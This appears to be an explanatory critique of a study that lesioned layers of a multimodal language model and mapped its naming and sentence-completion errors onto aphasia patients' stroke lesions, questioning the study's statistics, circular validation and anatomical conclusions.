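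Next, Fridriksson and colleagues damaged a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts both pictures and text. They made each damaged version by adding random noise to some of the weights in one of the model's 40 layers. They varied the layer, the share of units affected and the amount of noise, then discarded versions that made almost no errors or only one kind. They used the regressions to predict a human lesion from each remaining version's errors. They then compared that prediction with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar to that version's, and with the average lesions of random groups of five patients.

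| | Picture naming | Sentence completion |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 214 | 184 |
| Damaged versions of the model | 1,987 | 2,228 |
| Similar patients matched better than random ones | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| Mean gain in correlation | 0.013 | 0.071 |
| Median gain in correlation | 0.073 | 0.081 |

The similar patients would match better about half the time by chance. The mean gain for naming is far smaller than the median, so the failures must have been larger than the typical success. Fridriksson and colleagues report extremely small p-values, but they calculated these as if the damaged versions were independent. Many versions differ only slightly in their noise settings, and all were compared with the same patients, so the true uncertainty is greater.

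The design raises doubts about what a match means beyond those that Fridriksson and colleagues discuss. The study fitted its regressions to the same patients whose lesions it later used to check the predictions. If the regressions capture any real relationship between errors and damage, their prediction for almost any mix of errors should resemble the lesions of patients with similar errors. So invented error profiles would probably pass the test too. The random groups of patients control for the general similarity among left-hemisphere strokes, but not for this resemblance between patients with similar errors. A better control would use invented profiles with the same range of errors as the damaged models.

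Stroke anatomy creates another problem, because the regressions predict where damage lies, not which damage caused the errors. In the earlier example, all 40 patients with the deficit had damage to the irrelevant area B, but only 20 had damage to each half of the critical area A. A regression that predicted damage from the deficit would give a 100% chance of damage to B but only 50% to each half of A. Five patients with the same deficit would confirm this prediction, since all of them would have damage to B, even though damage to B does not cause the deficit.

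Fridriksson and colleagues recognize this problem in their supplementary analysis of the patients, where they used stepwise regression because neighbouring regions share a blood supply and are often damaged together. Far fewer regions remained as independent predictors than when each region was tested separately. But the regressions they applied to the language model predict each region separately, so they don't correct for regions being damaged together.

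All the patients had aphasia and a stroke confined to the left hemisphere. The researchers chose the 24 regions for their known links to language, so the method cannot associate a model's errors with the right hemisphere or any other region outside this list. Predictions were also generally more accurate for large regions that strokes often damage, which makes a close match easier to achieve for those regions.

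These limits affect the study's most interesting anatomical result. For language models that made many meaning-related errors, the predicted damage was further towards the ventral stream, a set of mainly temporal regions involved in word meaning. For models that made many sound-related errors, it was further towards the dorsal stream, which helps assemble speech sounds. Fridriksson and colleagues accept that this division may come from the patients and not from the language model. The linear regressions make that very likely, because each predicted lesion is a weighted sum of the error types, and the weights come only from the patients' data. Any system that made the same errors would receive the same predicted lesion, whatever its internal organization.

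Fridriksson and colleagues suggest reversing the comparison to see whether patients' different deficits match the effects of damaging different layers. That would provide more information about the language model, although each layer would still be a large group of components.

Researchers can also compare symptoms without using brain anatomy. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) scored the responses of damaged models for symptoms of aphasia. Symptoms appeared in 56.8% of responses after damage to attention and 59.4% after damage to feed-forward networks. The types of symptom differed more clearly, with feed-forward damage causing more problems with meaning, repetition and staying on topic. Within the feed-forward networks, damage to the weights that write to the residual stream caused the most symptoms. Removing a whole feed-forward network would have hidden this difference.
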